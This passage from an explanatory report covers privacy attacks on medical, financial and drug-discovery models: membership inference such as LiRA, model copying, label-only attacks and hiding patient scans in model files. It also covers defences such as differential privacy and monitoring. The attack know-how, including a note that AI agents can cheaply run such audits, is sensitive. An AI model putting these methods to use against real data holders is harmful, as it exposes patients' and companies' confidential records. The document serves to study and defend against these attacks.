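Withholding access also makes it harder for other scientists to check the company's claims, and it does not stop competitors from finding similar methods. Gabriele Corso, a developer of the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential to IsoDDE's results and expects other teams to match and then improve on them. Trade-secret law would allow that if they worked independently.

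A company that sells diagnoses cannot follow Isomorphic's example, because hospitals need an answer for each scan. A bank can keep its fraud detector in-house without selling access, but every payment it approves or refuses still gives fraudsters a little information about the detector.

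## Leaks of patient, customer and compound data

Copying what a provider's model can do is a different attack from finding out which records it was trained on. Someone can reproduce a diagnostic model without learning anything about a particular patient, or discover that a patient's scan was in the training data without building a useful copy.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tests whether a model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained only on data from people with HIV, finding someone's blood results in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Finding a compound there suggests that a company is actively researching it. An attack on a bank's model may reveal only that someone is a customer, which usually matters less.

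### Recognising a record the model has seen

Models tend to be unusually confident about records from their training data. But high confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was used in training, because some scans are easy for any model to classify. The attacker therefore trains several "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the protected model resembles.

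Suppose the shadow models that never saw a patient's scan give the correct diagnosis average log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73). Those that trained on it average 3 (0.95), and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. If the protected model returns 0.95, the likelihood ratio is

e^(−(3 − 3)²/2) / e^(−(3 − 1)²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4

so this answer is 7.4 times as likely if the scan was in the training data. One of the strongest known attacks, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), works this way.

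The chance that a record with a ratio of 7.4 was in the training data depends on what share of the attacker's candidates were. It is 88% if half of them were, but only 7% if one in 100 was. The attacker could count only log-odds above 4.1 as a match, which would find 14% of the training records and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the other records. If one candidate in 100 was in the training data, 58% of those matches would be right.

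Researchers therefore usually report how many training records an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) says this measure fits the GDPR's test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single out a person.

Others doubt that the threat is serious. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference threatens privacy only when its result is unequivocal, which is very rare, and that the attacks are less effective against models that perform well on new data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that releasing a model is fundamentally different from releasing its training data.

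### Which compounds a drug-discovery model exposes

The best evidence on leaks in drug discovery comes from Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*. They trained neural networks to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier (859 training molecules), causes mutations (3,264), binds to a chosen protein (48,837) or blocks a potassium channel (137,853), which can harm the heart. They represented the molecules in six ways, attacked the networks with LiRA and a related method, RMIA, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

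With a threshold strict enough to produce no false positives in the test, the attacks typically found between 9 and 26 of the 859 blood–brain barrier molecules in the training data, compared with two for guessing. Against one representative model, LiRA found 23, and the two attacks together found 53. With ten false positives allowed, LiRA found 100. The attacks found a smaller share of the molecules in larger datasets, and on the two largest, only one attack beat guessing at the strictest threshold.

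A threshold that no molecule from outside the training set passed in the test can still produce false positives elsewhere. If it sits just above the highest score among about 859 such molecules, roughly one new outside molecule in 860 will pass it. A competitor who checked 10,000 outside molecules along with all 859 training molecules would expect about 12 false matches and 23 true ones. These matches would be a useful lead, but they would not prove that the company was working on any particular compound.

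The few molecules that leak may be the most important ones. LiRA found 23 molecules, and 21 of them belonged to the rarer class, those that cannot cross the barrier, which made up only about a quarter of the dataset. In the two largest datasets, the detection rate for the rarer class was up to 20 times the overall rate. In drug screening, the rare class often contains the compounds that work. Molecules unlike the rest of the training data also tended to be easier to identify, and these may include compounds based on a company's newest ideas.

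Krüger and colleagues found that models representing molecules as graphs leaked least, with a typical detection rate 66% lower on average than for the other representations. On the two largest datasets, only graph models kept both attacks from beating guessing at the strictest threshold. Graph models were also among the most accurate, so a provider might reduce the leak by using them without losing much accuracy.

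The paper's title refers to publishing models, but the attacker used only the scores the models returned. The results therefore also apply to a paid service that returns detailed scores. The attacker would have to pay for queries, but LiRA needs only one score per candidate molecule. If the service returned rounded scores or only labels, the attacker would get less information.

The attacker also needs molecules similar to the provider's to train the shadow models. The attacks may work less well on private collections, which often contain unfamiliar chemistry. The study did not test models that predict a number, such as binding strength. *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models* (2025) later tested language models that describe or generate molecules, and found that some compressed versions were easier to attack than others.

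### Using a copy as a private testing ground

Someone who has copied a model can run membership inference on the copy instead of the protected model, as *SoK* notes. This happens offline, where the provider can't see it, like the face reconstruction described earlier. The copy cannot hold more information about the provider's records than the answers it was trained on, so the advantages of attacking it are secrecy and convenience.

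Karmakar and Basu (2023) report an early test in *Marich*. Their method picks informative queries from public data and needs only the labels the model returns. After copying models this way, they ran membership inference on both the originals and the copies. The table gives three of their results.

| Original model | Queries | Accuracy: original / copy | Membership inference accuracy: original / copy |
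|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,863 | 90.8% / 74.0% | 88.0% / 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8,429 | 91.8% / 56.1% | 93.6% / 90.4% |
| BBC news articles | 1,070 | 98.7% / 87.0% | 98.6% / 94.4% |

These results are less alarming than they look because the outsiders came from different collections. The outsiders were images of handwritten letters for the digit and photograph models, and articles from another source for the news model. An attacker could do well by telling a photograph from a letter, even if the model had memorised no particular photograph. That may be why a copy that was only 56% accurate did almost as well as the original. The test provides little evidence about whether a copy could distinguish one patient's scan from a similar patient's.

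In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test, in which the original model's training records and the records it had not seen came from the same dataset. They distilled models using other records from that dataset, labelled with the original's full probabilities. The datasets included hospital records and shopping histories. Distillation made membership inference less accurate on average but gave some records almost no protection. For 5% of the hospital records, the inference accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

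The distilled model never saw these records, so the information must have reached it through the original model's answers to other inputs. In one example, the original had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, which slightly changed its answers for other reddish pictures. The researchers used predictions on ten of these pictures, only two of which showed birds, to tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot photograph had been in the training data.

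The stronger version of their attack requires knowing which inputs trained the distilled model. A copier chooses the queries and so knows this. But the copier also needs data similar to the provider's and must train many shadow models, typically 100 in these experiments.

Similarly, *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that none of the language model distillation methods it tested fully protected the original model's training data, although smaller distilled models often leaked less of it.

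### Training that limits each record's influence

Differential privacy tackles the leak during training. It requires that adding or removing any single record barely changes the probability of any result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To provide this guarantee, the provider limits how much each record can change the model's parameters in a training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. If the limit is 1 and an unusual scan would have changed the parameters by 8, the provider scales that change down to 1.

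Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. An attacker who initially puts the chance that a patient was in the data at 1% can therefore justify raising that estimate to at most about 2.7%. At an ε of 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the same estimate could in principle rise to 99.6%. Real attacks may fall far short of that limit, but the guarantee at this ε is very weak.

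The differential privacy guarantee also covers anything computed from the model's answers, including a copy, and does not weaken with more queries. But it applies to whatever the provider counts as one record. If each scan is a separate record and a patient contributed five, an ε of 1 per scan becomes 5 for the patient, whose data could then change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to 148.

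*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. Models often remained clinically useful at an ε of about 10, especially in imaging, but often lost substantial accuracy at an ε of about 1. The losses were larger on small or varied datasets, and several studies found that training with differential privacy widened performance gaps between groups of patients.

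*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) shows, using chest X-rays, that the starting point matters a great deal. The table gives results for the paper's smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks an image with a given finding above one without it, averaged over five findings. Guessing scores 50.

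| What the model had learned from first | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 88.5 | 76.4 | 59.4 |
| Web images, without labels | 90.2 | 81.1 | 77.9 |
| Other chest X-rays | 94.3 | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| Other chest X-rays, learned privately | 87.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 |

A model already trained on other X-rays has less to learn from the noisy training. But those X-rays also belong to patients, and the privacy guarantee covers them only in the last row of the table. The gallbladder-cancer model was trained on only about a tenth as many images as this dataset contains, so private training might reduce its performance even more.

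Differential privacy does not stop copying, because a copier wants the patterns that many records share, and private training is designed to preserve those. Karmakar and Basu trained digit classifiers with an ε of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Copies of these were only about 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than a copy of the ordinary model. When they instead added noise to the model's answers, the copy's accuracy fell slightly at an ε of 2 or 8 and significantly at 0.25.

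### Labels, monitors and watermarks

Label-only answers remove the confidence scores that LiRA relies on, but the attacker can still guess that every record the model classifies correctly was in its training data. If half the candidates were, this guess is right with a probability of

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2.

For a model that is 48 percentage points more accurate on its training data, that gives 74%.

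In *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Dai and Lu (2025) improved on this guess by checking whether the label stays the same when the input changes slightly, since labels for training records tend to be more stable. Their attack was 82.5% accurate on a model with that 48-point gap, which sorted enzymes into six classes. Across three protein datasets, it did about as well as attacks that use probabilities.

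This also shows that graph models are vulnerable, although these had memorised far more than a good commercial model should. Accuracy was between 67% and 70% where the gap was about 27 to 34 points. A provider can therefore reduce the leak by preventing the model from memorising its training data, whatever form the model's answers take.

Models that write text may be harder to attack this way. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing attacks that used only the generated text did much worse than those that used scores.

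Explaining a model's decisions can undo the privacy gained by limiting its outputs. Allana and colleagues warn that some explanation methods show examples from the training data. A diagnostic service that displayed "similar past cases" might disclose patients' records without any attack.

Query monitoring can help against the label-only attack, because Dai and Lu used 1,000 altered versions of each record. PRADA might detect so many near-identical inputs, although the attack still worked to some extent with ten or fewer versions. A single query for a detailed score is much harder to detect. The provider cannot see an attacker probing a stolen copy of the model, so monitoring has to detect the copying before it succeeds.

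Watermarks do not protect the training records, because the copier may have finished testing a copied model before the provider identifies it. Private training could weaken dataset inference as proof of ownership, because dataset inference relies on traces of those records.

### When the customer holds the file

Some hospitals and drug companies will not send scans or unpublished compounds to an outside service, so the provider installs the model on their computers. This keeps the customer's queries private and spares the provider from storing them. But the customer then has the model, and can query it without limit and examine its parameters. The provider can no longer monitor queries, and it cannot rely on altering the answers, because the customer may be able to run the model without the software that alters them.

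The model file can also give an attacker more information than the model's outputs do. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) considers attackers who see only a clinical model's outputs and others who see its parameters. Both try to work out which groups of patients the model learned from, rather than which individuals. *Extracting Training Data from Molecular Pre-Trained Models* warns that companies that share molecular models might allow others to recover the private molecules used in training. This would be worse than membership inference, because the attacker would not need to know the molecule beforehand.

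A locked device could hide the model file, but the customer could still send the model unlimited queries without the provider seeing them. The provider therefore has to protect the training records before delivering the model. It can train the model with a privacy-preserving method, leave out records it does not need, and test the finished model for leaks.

AI agents can test clinical models for security weaknesses cheaply. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents written instructions for four security tests, including membership inference. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 36 of their audits without help, at about 67 and 44 cents per audit. A dishonest customer could run the same tests for a similar price.

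An outside developer who trains a model on a hospital's computers could hide compressed patient scans in the model file and take them away, as Li, Ayache and Delingette (2022) showed in *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images*. A file of 828 megabytes could hold 100 CT scans at reduced resolution, and a liver-outlining model trained on stolen scans did about as well as one trained on the originals. About 600 megabytes of the file, roughly the size of an ordinary image model, was the network needed to reconstruct the scans, so a large file is not a reliable warning sign. The hospital would do better to check the code that the developer runs on its data.
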